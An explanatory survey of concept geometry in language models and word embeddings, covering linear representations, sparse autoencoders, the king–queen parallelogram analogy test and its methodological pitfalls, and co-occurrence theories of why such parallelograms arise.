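# The geometry of concepts in language models: parallelogram, crystal and hierarchical structures

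## What it means for concepts to have a geometry

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents words and concepts as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A list of n numbers fixes a point in n-dimensional space, so words and concepts have positions inside the model, and researchers can measure the distances and angles between them. Several groups report that related concepts form regular shapes. For example, man, woman, king and queen lie near the corners of a parallelogram, and the categories of a taxonomy lie at the corners of triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Such a shape may reflect how the model organises concepts. It may also result from the statistics of words in text, the odd properties of spaces with thousands of dimensions, or the method of measurement.

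### From text to vectors

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The tokens a model can handle form its vocabulary. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The model learns a vector for each token, called its input embedding. All the input embeddings in a model have the same number of coordinates. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists 768 coordinates for the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 for the smallest Llama 2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

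The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind). Each layer combines information from the tokens in the text and adds its output to each token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is a token's vector at a given layer. The input embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence, but its activation a few layers up differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Getting a vector for "bank" from a middle layer therefore requires choosing example sentences, and Luisto notes that this choice considerably affects the geometry.

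At the end of the stack the model turns the last activation into a prediction. Every token y in the vocabulary has a second vector for this purpose, the unembedding vector γ(y). The model takes the dot product of γ(y) with the final activation λ(x) of the text x, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the prediction as

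P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

A higher dot product means a more probable token. Dividing the formula for "queen" by the formula for "king" and taking logarithms gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The activation's component along the vector from "king" to "queen" therefore determines the odds between the two words. If the vector from "man" to "woman" points the same way, the component along that single direction determines the odds for both pairs.

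### Sparse autoencoders

The single coordinates of an activation rarely match anything a person would recognise as a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations to find better units. Its encoder converts an activation x into a list of strengths f₁, …, f_M, none of them negative and almost all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned dictionary:

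x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b,

where b is a constant offset. Training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f).

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many dictionary entries at once, and the number λ (unrelated to the activation λ(x) above) sets its weight. Early SAEs used the sum of the strengths as the penalty. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses the number of non-zero strengths instead. Without a penalty, a dictionary with many more entries than dimensions could rebuild each activation perfectly in countless ways, and no single entry would need to mean anything.

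An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary. Its strength changes from token to token, but its decoder vector d_i stays fixed, and researchers treat this vector as the feature's position in space. Lieberum and colleagues rescale every decoder vector to length one throughout training, so these vectors differ only in direction. Their smallest dictionaries have about 16,400 entries.

These positions depend on the SAE's training as well as on the language model. To avoid confusing the two, Lieberum and colleagues call dictionary entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for concepts that the model itself might contain. The distinction matters for geometry because a pattern among decoder vectors could in principle reflect the sparsity penalty rather than the model.

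### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature of the input has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that only a few features are active at once. Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear" that other researchers had not separated: the difference vectors for a concept, such as queen minus king and woman minus man, are parallel; a linear function of an activation gives the concept's value; and adding a suitable vector to an activation changes that concept without changing others.

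How well the linear representation hypothesis holds depends on whether it covers all features or only some. The claim about all features has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it also finds abundant evidence that single directions approximate some concepts well. The claim about only some features is hard to refute because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, its defenders can dismiss any failure as a feature the claim never covered. They want each claim tied to one model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems the right standard for claims about shapes too.

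An SAE cannot show whether a model builds its activations by adding up fixed directions, because the SAE's decoder describes all activations that way by construction. Only the reconstruction error shows how well that description fits.

### Parallelograms and trapezoids

A difference vector runs from one concept to another: woman − man is the vector that takes man to woman. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

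cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length has no effect on it.

Four concepts a, b, c, d form a parallelogram when b − a is approximately equal to d − c. Suppose a model had only two dimensions and placed man at (1, 0), woman at (1, 1), king at (4, 0) and queen at (4, 1). The condition holds exactly, because woman − man and queen − king are both (0, 1), the step from male to female. The other two edges also match, because king − man and queen − woman are both (3, 0), the step from commoner to royal. It follows that king − man + woman equals (4, 1), the position of queen. Researchers used that sum to test word vectors long before the current models.

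If queen moves up to (4, 2), queen − king becomes (0, 2), which is twice as long as woman − man but still has a cosine of 1 with it. Four concepts form a trapezoid when their differences b − a and d − c have the same direction but different lengths. The step from commoner to royal is no longer the same for both pairs, because king − man is still (3, 0) but queen − woman is now (3, 1), at an angle of about 18° to it. The sum king − man + woman therefore falls one unit short of queen. Li and colleagues accordingly read a parallelogram as evidence of two relations and a trapezoid as evidence of one. Their example of a trapezoid is Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, where the shared direction is the step from country to capital.

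Real vectors never satisfy these conditions exactly, so every study needs a measure of how close they come. A parallelogram requires a small distance between the two difference vectors, while a trapezoid is a weaker claim that requires only a high cosine between them.

A further difficulty is that right angles, unlike exact parallels, depend on the choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues show that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to all the unembedding vectors, apply a compensating one to the final activations, and leave every prediction of the model unchanged. Training depends only on the predictions, so it cannot favour one set of coordinates over another. In the two-dimensional example, take the transformation that slides each point sideways by its height, from (x, y) to (x + y, y). The original four points become (1, 0), (2, 1), (4, 0) and (5, 1). Woman − man and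 queen − king are now both (1, 1), so the points still form a parallelogram. But king − man is still (3, 0), so the angle between the two relations has fallen from 90° to 45°. Anyone who claims that two concepts are orthogonal therefore needs a reason for choosing the coordinates in which they measured the angle. Some researchers first whiten the vectors, which means transforming them so that they spread equally in all directions.

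Principal components describe that spread by direction. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction in which they vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For the original four points, the first component is the horizontal, royal axis. The variance is 2.25 along it and 0.25 along the vertical axis, so it accounts for 90% of the total. Analysts often keep only the first few components so that they can plot data with thousands of dimensions on a page. However, the largest variation may be unrelated to meaning. Li and colleagues examined difference vectors between words at the lowest layer of Gemma 2 2B and found that the first component mainly tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens.

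### Angles in thousands of dimensions

Intuitions about angles from two and three dimensions are misleading in higher dimensions. If two random vectors in n dimensions have length one, and every direction is equally likely, we can rotate the coordinate system so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/n. Positive and negative values of the cosine are equally likely, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√n.

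In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.58, and every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.022, which corresponds to angles within about 1.3° of a right angle. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution for n dimensions, in which the density at a cosine z is proportional to (1 − z²) raised to the power (n − 3)/2. For n = 2,048, the density at a cosine of 0.5 is less than 10⁻¹²⁷ of the density at zero.

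Near-orthogonality is thus the default in such a space, so a cosine of 0.02 between two concepts is no evidence that the model has arranged them at right angles. Near-orthogonality may also be useful to models. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features almost orthogonal directions, with slight interference between them, and proposed that large models do the same. An angle close to 90° fits this proposal and chance equally well. By contrast, independent random directions are almost never nearly parallel.

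Difference vectors that start from the same vector are not independent, though. If a, b and c are random vectors of length one, all nearly at right angles to each other, then the dot product of b − a with c − a is about a · a = 1. Each difference has length about √2, so the cosine between them is about 0.5. This means bird − animal and fish − animal would be roughly 60° apart even if all three words had random vectors, because both differences start from animal.

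The vectors of real models also aren't spread evenly. Luisto measured the cosine between all pairs of input embeddings in several models and found a mean of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 for one version of BERT, an older language model. Random vectors of the same width, 768, would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036. A cosine of 0.3 between two GPT-2 tokens is therefore close to average for that model, though it would be extremely unusual between random vectors.

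### Three questions for every case

These difficulties suggest checking three things about any reported shape: whether it is stronger than in a suitable baseline, whether it also holds for held-out words, and whether changing it changes what the model does.

A suitable baseline removes only the relation under study and keeps as much of the rest of the data as possible. Random vectors remove too much, as the GPT-2 figures show. A shuffled baseline keeps the model's real vectors, with all their crowding, and re-pairs them with words at random. Lee and colleagues describe one such test, in which Guo and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings lined up with attributes such as gender, age and occupation more closely than under random re-pairing. Beating this baseline rules out crowding alone as the explanation, but it does not show that a linear structure is the best description of what remains.

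Testing on held-out words matters most when a method uses labels to find its directions, as linear discriminant analysis does. With 2,048 dimensions and only 50 words in general position, a flat boundary can perfectly separate any two groups of those words, even if the groups were chosen at random. Good separation on the words used to fit the boundary is therefore worthless as evidence. In one analysis, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a classifier to 80% of the SAE features and testing it on the other 20%.

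Neither check shows whether the model uses the shape. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, which means that a concept can be read from an activation, and using it, which means that later computation depends on it. Only an intervention can establish use. When researchers at Anthropic increased the strength of an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. Park and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that a concept's vector should also leave unrelated concepts unchanged. Adding the vector for male to female to the activation of "He is the monarch of England," should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "king" over its French equivalent, "roi".

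## King, queen and the analogy test in word vectors

The idea that an analogy is a parallelogram comes from psychology and is forty years older than the word vectors that made it famous. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) started from ratings collected by the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people how dissimilar 30 common mammals were, two at a time. A scaling program then placed the animals in a three-dimensional space so that the distances matched the ratings as closely as possible. The dimensions roughly corresponded to size, ferocity and resemblance to humans.

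Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people answer "a is to b as c is to what?" by choosing the animal nearest to the point b − a + c, the fourth corner of the parallelogram. They gave 35 students 30 problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four animals to choose from. The students ranked the animal nearest to the predicted point first in 70.9% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and ranked the farthest animal first in fewer than 5%. In a later experiment, students learned about three invented animals only through analogies, such as "sheep is to cat as bof is to bear". The students' ratings of how much each invented animal differed from the real ones correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in the space.

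Rumelhart and Abrahamson saw that hierarchies did not fit the model, since a space of animals has no obvious place for the word "animal". They claimed only that people's actual method "seems to be isomorphic" to the parallelogram rule, meaning that it gives the same answers but need not involve the same steps.

### The test for word vectors

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues applied the same rule to vectors learned from text, including those of their program word2vec. It trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and keeps the learned weights as word vectors. Unlike an activation in a language model, a word2vec vector is the same in every sentence. Nothing in the training mentions analogies. For a problem such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", with a = man, b = woman and c = king, the test has four steps:

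1. Compute b − a + c, here woman − man + king.
2. Rank every word in the vocabulary by the cosine between its vector and this sum.
3. Exclude the three input words a, b and c from the ranking.
4. Take the top remaining word as the answer, and count it as correct only if it is the expected word d, here queen.

The standard collection contains 19,544 such questions in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies, plurals and male–female pairs. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, put typical scores between 40% and 75%. A random guess from such a large vocabulary would almost never be right, so these scores looked like strong evidence that a relation is a constant step in the space.

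The test score depends heavily on the third step, which excludes the input words. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained word2vec on Wikipedia and other web text and ran the test with and without the exclusion. Without it, the word nearest to b − a + c was c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, so adding b − a usually didn't move the vector far enough from c to make another word nearest. The exclusion raises the score but provides no evidence about the geometry, although, as Linzen concedes, people solving an analogy wouldn't answer with an input word either.

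### How a short offset passes the test

The sum stays near c when a and b are close together, because b − a is then short. Excluding c promotes its nearest neighbour, and this may be the right answer for reasons unrelated to b − a. A two-dimensional example shows how far this can go. Suppose dog is at (10, 2), dogs at (9, 2), horse at (0, 10) and horses at (1, 10). The step from dog to dogs is (−1, 0) and the step from horse to horses is (1, 0). These steps point in exactly opposite directions, so the two pairs share no common plural direction at all. The test computes dogs − dog + horse = (−1, 10). Suppose the only other words are saddle and barn:

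| Word | Position | Cosine with (−1, 10) | Cosine with (−6, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse (excluded) | (0, 10) | 0.995 | 0.857 |
| horses | (1, 10) | 0.980 | 0.802 |
| saddle | (−5, 10) | 0.934 | 0.997 |
| barn | (5, 10) | 0.845 | 0.537 |

With horse excluded, the answer is horses, which counts as a success. In the last column, dogs is at (4, 2) instead, which makes the step from dog to dogs six times as long in the same direction. The sum is now (−6, 10), the answer is saddle, and the test correctly fails. A correct answer is therefore informative only if the offset is long compared with the gaps between c and its neighbours. The cosine between the two steps is −1 in both versions, so checking it would have revealed the problem.

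Real word vectors behave much like this for some categories. Linzen ran a baseline that ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c, and it got 70% of the plurals right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45%. Across all categories, adding the offset was 60% accurate, 36 percentage points above the nearest-neighbour baseline. However, ranking vector spaces by accuracy can mislead. Of the three versions of word2vec that Linzen compared, the least accurate overall (53%) had the largest lead over the baseline (42 points), and so the best evidence for consistent offsets.

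Linzen's other check was to reverse the questions. If four words form a parallelogram, the step from Greece to Athens is as consistent as the step from Athens to Greece, so accuracy should not depend on the direction. Reversing the questions lowered accuracy from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, though some loss is expected for states because each has many cities.

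The algebra of the test explains why similarity matters so much. When all word vectors have length one, the dot product of a candidate w with the sum is

w · (b − a + c) = w · b − w · a + w · c.

Ranking words by their cosine with the sum is therefore the same as looking for a word that is similar to b and c and dissimilar to a. A word can rank first even if it isn't related to c in the way b is related to a. Rogers and colleagues tested the consequences on a harder collection of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. Accuracy fell as the words in a question got further apart. It was more than seven times as high for inflections such as follow and follows as for derived words such as govern and government, which tend to appear in quite different contexts.

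The exclusion rule can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the correct answer is white, which the third step has removed. Rogers and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a method trained on examples recovered relations that the arithmetic missed. The test can therefore give a low score when the vectors contain the relation, as well as a high score when they do not.

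The most useful test of how much of the original finding survives is *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality* (Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov, 2017), which compared the arithmetic with a demanding baseline on about 152,000 questions. The baseline was the correct answer's rank among b's neighbours or c's neighbours, whichever was better. The paper measured the arithmetic's improvement over this baseline in reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. The average gain was 0.42 for named entities such as countries and capitals, 0.35 for inflections, 0.11 for derived words and zero for other relations of meaning, such as part to whole or cause to effect.

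Male–female pairs were the clear exception in that last group. King and queen therefore illustrate a real, consistent offset, but they are not typical of relations of meaning in general. Finley and colleagues suspect that the words in each successful pair differ only in how often they appear near a few other words, which would make the parallelogram a product of text statistics.

### People's analogies

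The parallelogram began as a theory about people. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) tested it on people again, replacing Henley's ratings with modern word vectors from word2vec and GloVe. GloVe, which dates from 2014, was fitted directly to counts of how often words occur near each other. They collected about 30 answers to each of more than 800 analogy problems. For each problem, they ranked the vocabulary by the parallelogram rule and, separately, by similarity to c alone.

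When the two rules differed, similarity to c ranked people's answers higher than the parallelogram did in 57% of cases with GloVe and 54% with word2vec. The parallelogram predicted the most common answer to each problem about as well as similarity did, but it was worse at predicting the full range of answers.

People in a hurry might fall back on similarity because it is easier to judge, so Peterson and colleagues also asked people to rate directly how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between the difference vectors predicted these ratings well for pairs like farmer and tractor, where someone uses an instrument, but did not predict them at all for synonyms or opposites. This makes sense for synonyms at least, because car and auto resemble buy and purchase only in that the two words in each pair are close together, and the direction from one to the other is irrelevant.

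Two further experiments count against any version of the theory that gives each word a single fixed position. People who saw "angry : smile" and then "exhausted : run" rated the similarity of the two relations 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the reverse order, the rating was 2.36, probably because "exhausted : run" suggests that running causes exhaustion, while smiling does not cause anger. But the cosine between two difference vectors is the same in either order.

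People also accepted "nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" and "mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole", but rejected "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole". In a vector space, however, two relations that are both close to a third cannot be very far from each other. Peterson and colleagues leave open whether vectors that change with context, as activations do, could avoid these problems.

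### Language models as better analogists

If people produce answers that fit the parallelogram badly, the theory may be wrong, or people may be bad at producing analogies. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), including Griffiths, tried to separate these explanations by giving the same 846 problems to six language models. They used four wordings of each problem and repeated each wording ten times, which produced 203,040 responses. They then recruited 390 people to rate completed analogies from the largest group of problems, and excluded 13% of these raters for failing attention checks. Each rater judged how similar the relation between c and d was to the relation between a and b, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

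On average, the raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's answers. The table shows this advantage in rating points. The last column is for a test of the models' activations, which Liu and colleagues could run only on the four models with public weights.

| Model | Rating advantage over people | How well alignment in activations predicts ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.18 | – |
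| o4-mini | 0.17 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.13 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.08 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.006 (not significant) | 0.041 |

These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and they do not mean that the models' best answers are better than people's. The most common answer to a problem made up 85% of the models' responses but only 64% of people's, and people's rarer answers were often weak. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model had a significant advantage, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse than people. Some of the models' consistency comes from the sampling settings, which exclude the least likely words.

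Raters tended to prefer the models' answers to people's on problems where the models' answers had better parallelogram alignment, which Liu and colleagues measured as the cosine between b − a and d − c in GloVe. Strictly, this cosine measures the weaker trapezoid condition. A difference of one standard deviation in alignment went with a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in rating. Greater similarity to c went with slightly lower ratings. Rarer words also got higher ratings, but the effect of alignment remained when Liu and colleagues controlled for word frequency and when they looked only at the most common answers.

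Similarity to c therefore predicts the whole range of answers people and models give better than alignment does, but alignment is better at predicting which answers are good. This largely reconciles the new result with that of Peterson and colleagues. The earlier objections about the order of the pairs remain, because GloVe also gives each word one fixed position.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether making the parallelograms more exact would improve the results further. They built 123,454 analogies from 4,422 word pairs, some collected by hand and others suggested by Claude Opus 4.8, and removed every pair that appeared in the answers they wanted to predict. They used these analogies to train a single transformation of all the GloVe vectors that would bring b − a + c closer to d. The parallelogram rule's top word then matched a human answer 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%, and a model's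 answer 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%. The correlation between the rule's predictions and human ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

This is good evidence that the result depends on the parallelogram and isn't a quirk of GloVe. However, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. The training pairs also came from the same taxonomy of relations as most of the test problems, so the test used new word pairs but many of the same relations. Individual test words could also have appeared in training as part of other pairs.

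### A parallelogram outside the model

All of this geometry is in GloVe, a set of vectors separate from the models that produced the answers. To find out whether the models contain similar parallelograms, Liu and colleagues computed the same alignment on activations from every fourth layer of the four open models, both for words presented alone and for words inside a full analogy.

Alignment in GloVe predicted human ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.193. For the activations of words presented alone, the coefficients ranged from 0.033 to 0.094, as the table shows, and the activations of words in context predicted ratings even less well. Gemma-3-27B had the highest of these coefficients but one of the smallest rating advantages. There is therefore no sign that models with more parallelogram-like activations give better analogies, though four models are too few to be sure. Liu and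 colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the models represent the parallelogram internally.

Despite the paper's title, this is consistent with its support for the parallelogram theory, because the theory it supports concerns what makes an analogy good. Suppose a model completes "Paris is to France as Rome is to" by recalling which country Rome is in. It answers Italy without subtracting any vectors, and raters approve because the relation is the same. The four words also form a rough parallelogram in GloVe, because people write about capitals and countries in regular ways. The parallelogram then describes the answer correctly but doesn't show how the model reached it. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had allowed that people might also reach answers some other way, since they claimed only that the method was isomorphic to their rule.

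The negative result also has limits. Liu and colleagues tested whether alignment in raw activations predicts human ratings, which is not quite the same as whether the model uses a constant step to find its answer. Activations also carry information irrelevant to the relation, such as the word length that Li and colleagues found in Gemma 2, and this could hide a parallelogram that exists in only some of the dimensions. The choice of coordinates can matter a lot, since one transformation roughly doubled the rule's success in GloVe. A more direct test would do the arithmetic on the activations, in the dimensions that carry the relation, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

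## How parallelograms arise from word co-occurrence

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often words appear near each other in text. Any parallelogram among their vectors must therefore come from these co-occurrence counts or from the way the programs compress them into a few hundred dimensions. Finley and colleagues suspected that the counts were the source. Other researchers have worked out what conditions the counts would have to meet for queen − king to equal woman − man, and have checked whether counts from real text meet them.

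### Word2vec as a compressed table

Pick two nearby words from a text at random, and let P(i, j) be the probability that they are words i and j. Let P(i) be the overall frequency of word i. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

PMI is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, positive when they appear together more often, and negative when less often. Suppose king and queen each make up one word in 10,000. By chance, one in 100 million pairs of nearby words would be king and queen. If the actual rate is one in 10 million, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

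The PMI values for a whole vocabulary fill a square table with one row and one column per word. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed in 2014 that the usual version of word2vec implicitly factorises this table, which means that it finds vectors whose dot products reproduce the entries. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, w for the word itself and c for its appearances as a neighbour of other words. Training adjusts them to tell real neighbours apart from k words drawn at random, and the ideal solution is

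w_i · c_j = PMI(i, j) − log k.

A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million such entries, too many for vectors with a few hundred coordinates to match exactly, so the real solution is approximate. Levy and Goldberg found that a standard exact method of compressing the table judged word similarity at least as well as word2vec but did worse on analogies. They conjectured that word2vec does better on analogies because it gives some entries more weight than others. A theory based on the plain table may therefore miss part of what word2vec does.

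### Four words with two attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of text in which each word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. Each attribute affects which words appear together, independently of the other attributes. In the simplest version, every attribute has two equally common values. The ratio P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) is then a product with one factor per attribute. The factor is 1 + s if the two words share the attribute's value and 1 − s if they don't, where s is the attribute's strength, a number between 0 and 1.

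Suppose royalty has strength 0.5 and gender has strength 0.2. King and queen share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is (1 + 0.5)(1 − 0.2) = 1.2. The full table of ratios is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Taking logarithms turns 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4 into PMI values of 0.59, 0.18, −0.51 and −0.92.

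The best way to compress such a table uses its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that the table only rescales when it multiplies the list. Take the list (−1, −1, 1, 1), which marks the royal words. Multiplying it by man's row of ratios gives −1.8 − 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −2, which is twice man's entry in the list. The other three rows also double their entries, so the list is an eigenvector, and the factor of 2 is its eigenvalue. The ratios and the PMI values have the same four eigenvectors, with different eigenvalues:

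| Eigenvector | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue for ratios | Eigenvalue for PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.66 |
| Royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.20 |
| Gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Royalty × gender | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors. To get a word's coordinate, divide its entry by 2, so that the whole list has length one, and multiply by the square root of the eigenvalue, ignoring any minus sign. For PMI this gives:

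- man: (0.41, −0.74, −0.45)
- woman: (0.41, −0.74, 0.45)
- king: (0.41, 0.74, −0.45)
- queen: (0.41, 0.74, 0.45)

Queen − king and woman − man are both (0, 0, 0.90), so the four words form an exact parallelogram. It is also a rectangle, because the royal step (0, 1.48, 0) is at right angles to the gender step. Changing the coordinates can remove the right angle but keeps opposite sides parallel, as it does for a language model's unembedding vectors.

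The parallelogram is exact because the logarithm turns a product of factors into a sum. Each attribute adds its own term to the PMI, so changing a word from male to female changes only the gender term, whether or not the word is royal. Korchinski and colleagues prove that this holds for any number d of attributes of any strength. The PMI table then has at most d + 1 eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, and each word's coordinates are a linear function of its attributes plus a constant.

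### Dimensions, logarithms and missing pairs

Korchinski and colleagues wanted to explain four earlier observations about analogies in real word vectors. Analogies already appear in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their accuracy rises as dimensions are added, then levels off. They work better with logarithms of the co-occurrence ratios than with the ratios themselves. They also persist when the word pairs that illustrate them are deleted.

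In the four-word example, royalty has a larger eigenvalue than gender, so vectors that keep only the constant and royalty dimensions put king and queen at the same point. Adding the gender dimension separates them and completes the parallelogram. PMI has no further dimensions to add, so accuracy levels off. The ratios, however, also have an eigenvector for royalty × gender, which adds a fourth coordinate of ±0.32. With all four dimensions, the vectors reproduce the table of ratios perfectly but no longer form a parallelogram. Queen − king is (0, 0, 0.89, 0.63) and woman − man is (0, 0, 0.89, −0.63), so their cosine is only 1/3.

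In simulations with eight attributes and 256 words, vectors from the PMI table solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions. Vectors from the ratios did well only when the attributes had nearly equal strengths. Otherwise, some combinations of strong attributes had larger eigenvalues than weak single attributes, so the vectors captured those combinations first. Results were similar on Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the standard analogy questions. Logarithms gave higher accuracy than ratios, and the accuracy levelled off at high dimension. Korchinski and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is the nearest word in the whole vocabulary, including the input words, which avoids the main problem Linzen found in the usual test.

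*Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) found that removing every passage that contains both members of a pair, such as king and queen or man and woman, does not destroy the parallelogram. The paper concluded that these direct co-occurrences are not the main reason the vectors of such pairs differ in a regular way.

In the model of text, gender affects how often a word co-occurs with words across the whole vocabulary, not only with its opposite-gender counterpart. With eight attributes, the table has 65,536 entries, and only 256 of them, one in each row, link a word to its exact counterpart of the other gender. Replacing those 256 with zeros barely changes the largest eigenvectors, because the remaining entries still separate male from female words. For example, "queen" appears near "her" more often than "king" does,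 and "woman" does so more often than "man". Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on the Wikipedia table and found little loss of accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that parallelograms come from memorised pairs, but they could still come from text statistics, because the remaining entries also record co-occurrence.

Real text breaks the exact parallelogram in several ways. "Queen" often appears near "bee", but "king" does not, and no general effect of gender would produce that difference. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings complicate the statistics. Attributes may also interact, which brings back something like the royalty × gender eigenvector even after taking logarithms. Random errors in the counts mainly affect the later dimensions, because the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while those of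 random noise grow only with its square root. Including too many of these later dimensions lowers accuracy.

The theory also allows for combinations of attributes that have no word, which exist in every language. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed about 98% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise. Analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions.

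This theory depends mainly on the assumption that attributes act independently, which is close to assuming that the parallelogram is already in the co-occurrence statistics. The derivation then shows that compressing the statistics preserves it. The assumption is still informative because it suggests which relations should fail to form parallelograms. Going from male to female plausibly changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. Going from wheel to car, or from a cause to its effect, changes more than one, which fits Finley and colleagues' finding that vector arithmetic added nothing for most such relations.

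### Two earlier explanations

GloVe's designers had conjectured that king is to queen as man is to woman when, for every word w,

P(w | king) / P(w | queen) = P(w | man) / P(w | woman),

where P(w | king) is the probability of finding w near king. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for word2vec vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly. The proof is short: taking logarithms turns each ratio into a difference of PMI values, and so into the dot product of w's context vector with a difference vector. If two difference vectors have the same dot product with every context vector, and the context vectors span the space, then the difference vectors are equal. The model of Korchinski and colleagues satisfies the ratio condition exactly when it has no noise, so it gives a reason why the condition might hold.

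The main theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues uses a different quantity, co-occurrence shifted PMI, defined as PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y). Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as this quantity increases. An analogy requires opposite sides to have equal lengths, so the shifted PMI must be the same for king–queen as for man–woman, and the same for king–man as for queen–woman. The four points must also lie in one plane.

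These conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient for a parallelogram. For example, the steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (3, 1) to (4, 0) lie in a plane and have equal lengths, and their starting points are as far apart as their end points, but the steps are at right angles to each other. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) also argues that real analogies are unlikely to lie in a common plane, because their difference vectors are not parallel enough.

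Some of the theorem's other assumptions are doubtful. A revised version of the paper lists them, including the assumption that a word's two vectors, w and c, differ only by a common scale. This would require a table with no negative eigenvalues, but Allen and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Analogies Explained* that real PMI tables have them.

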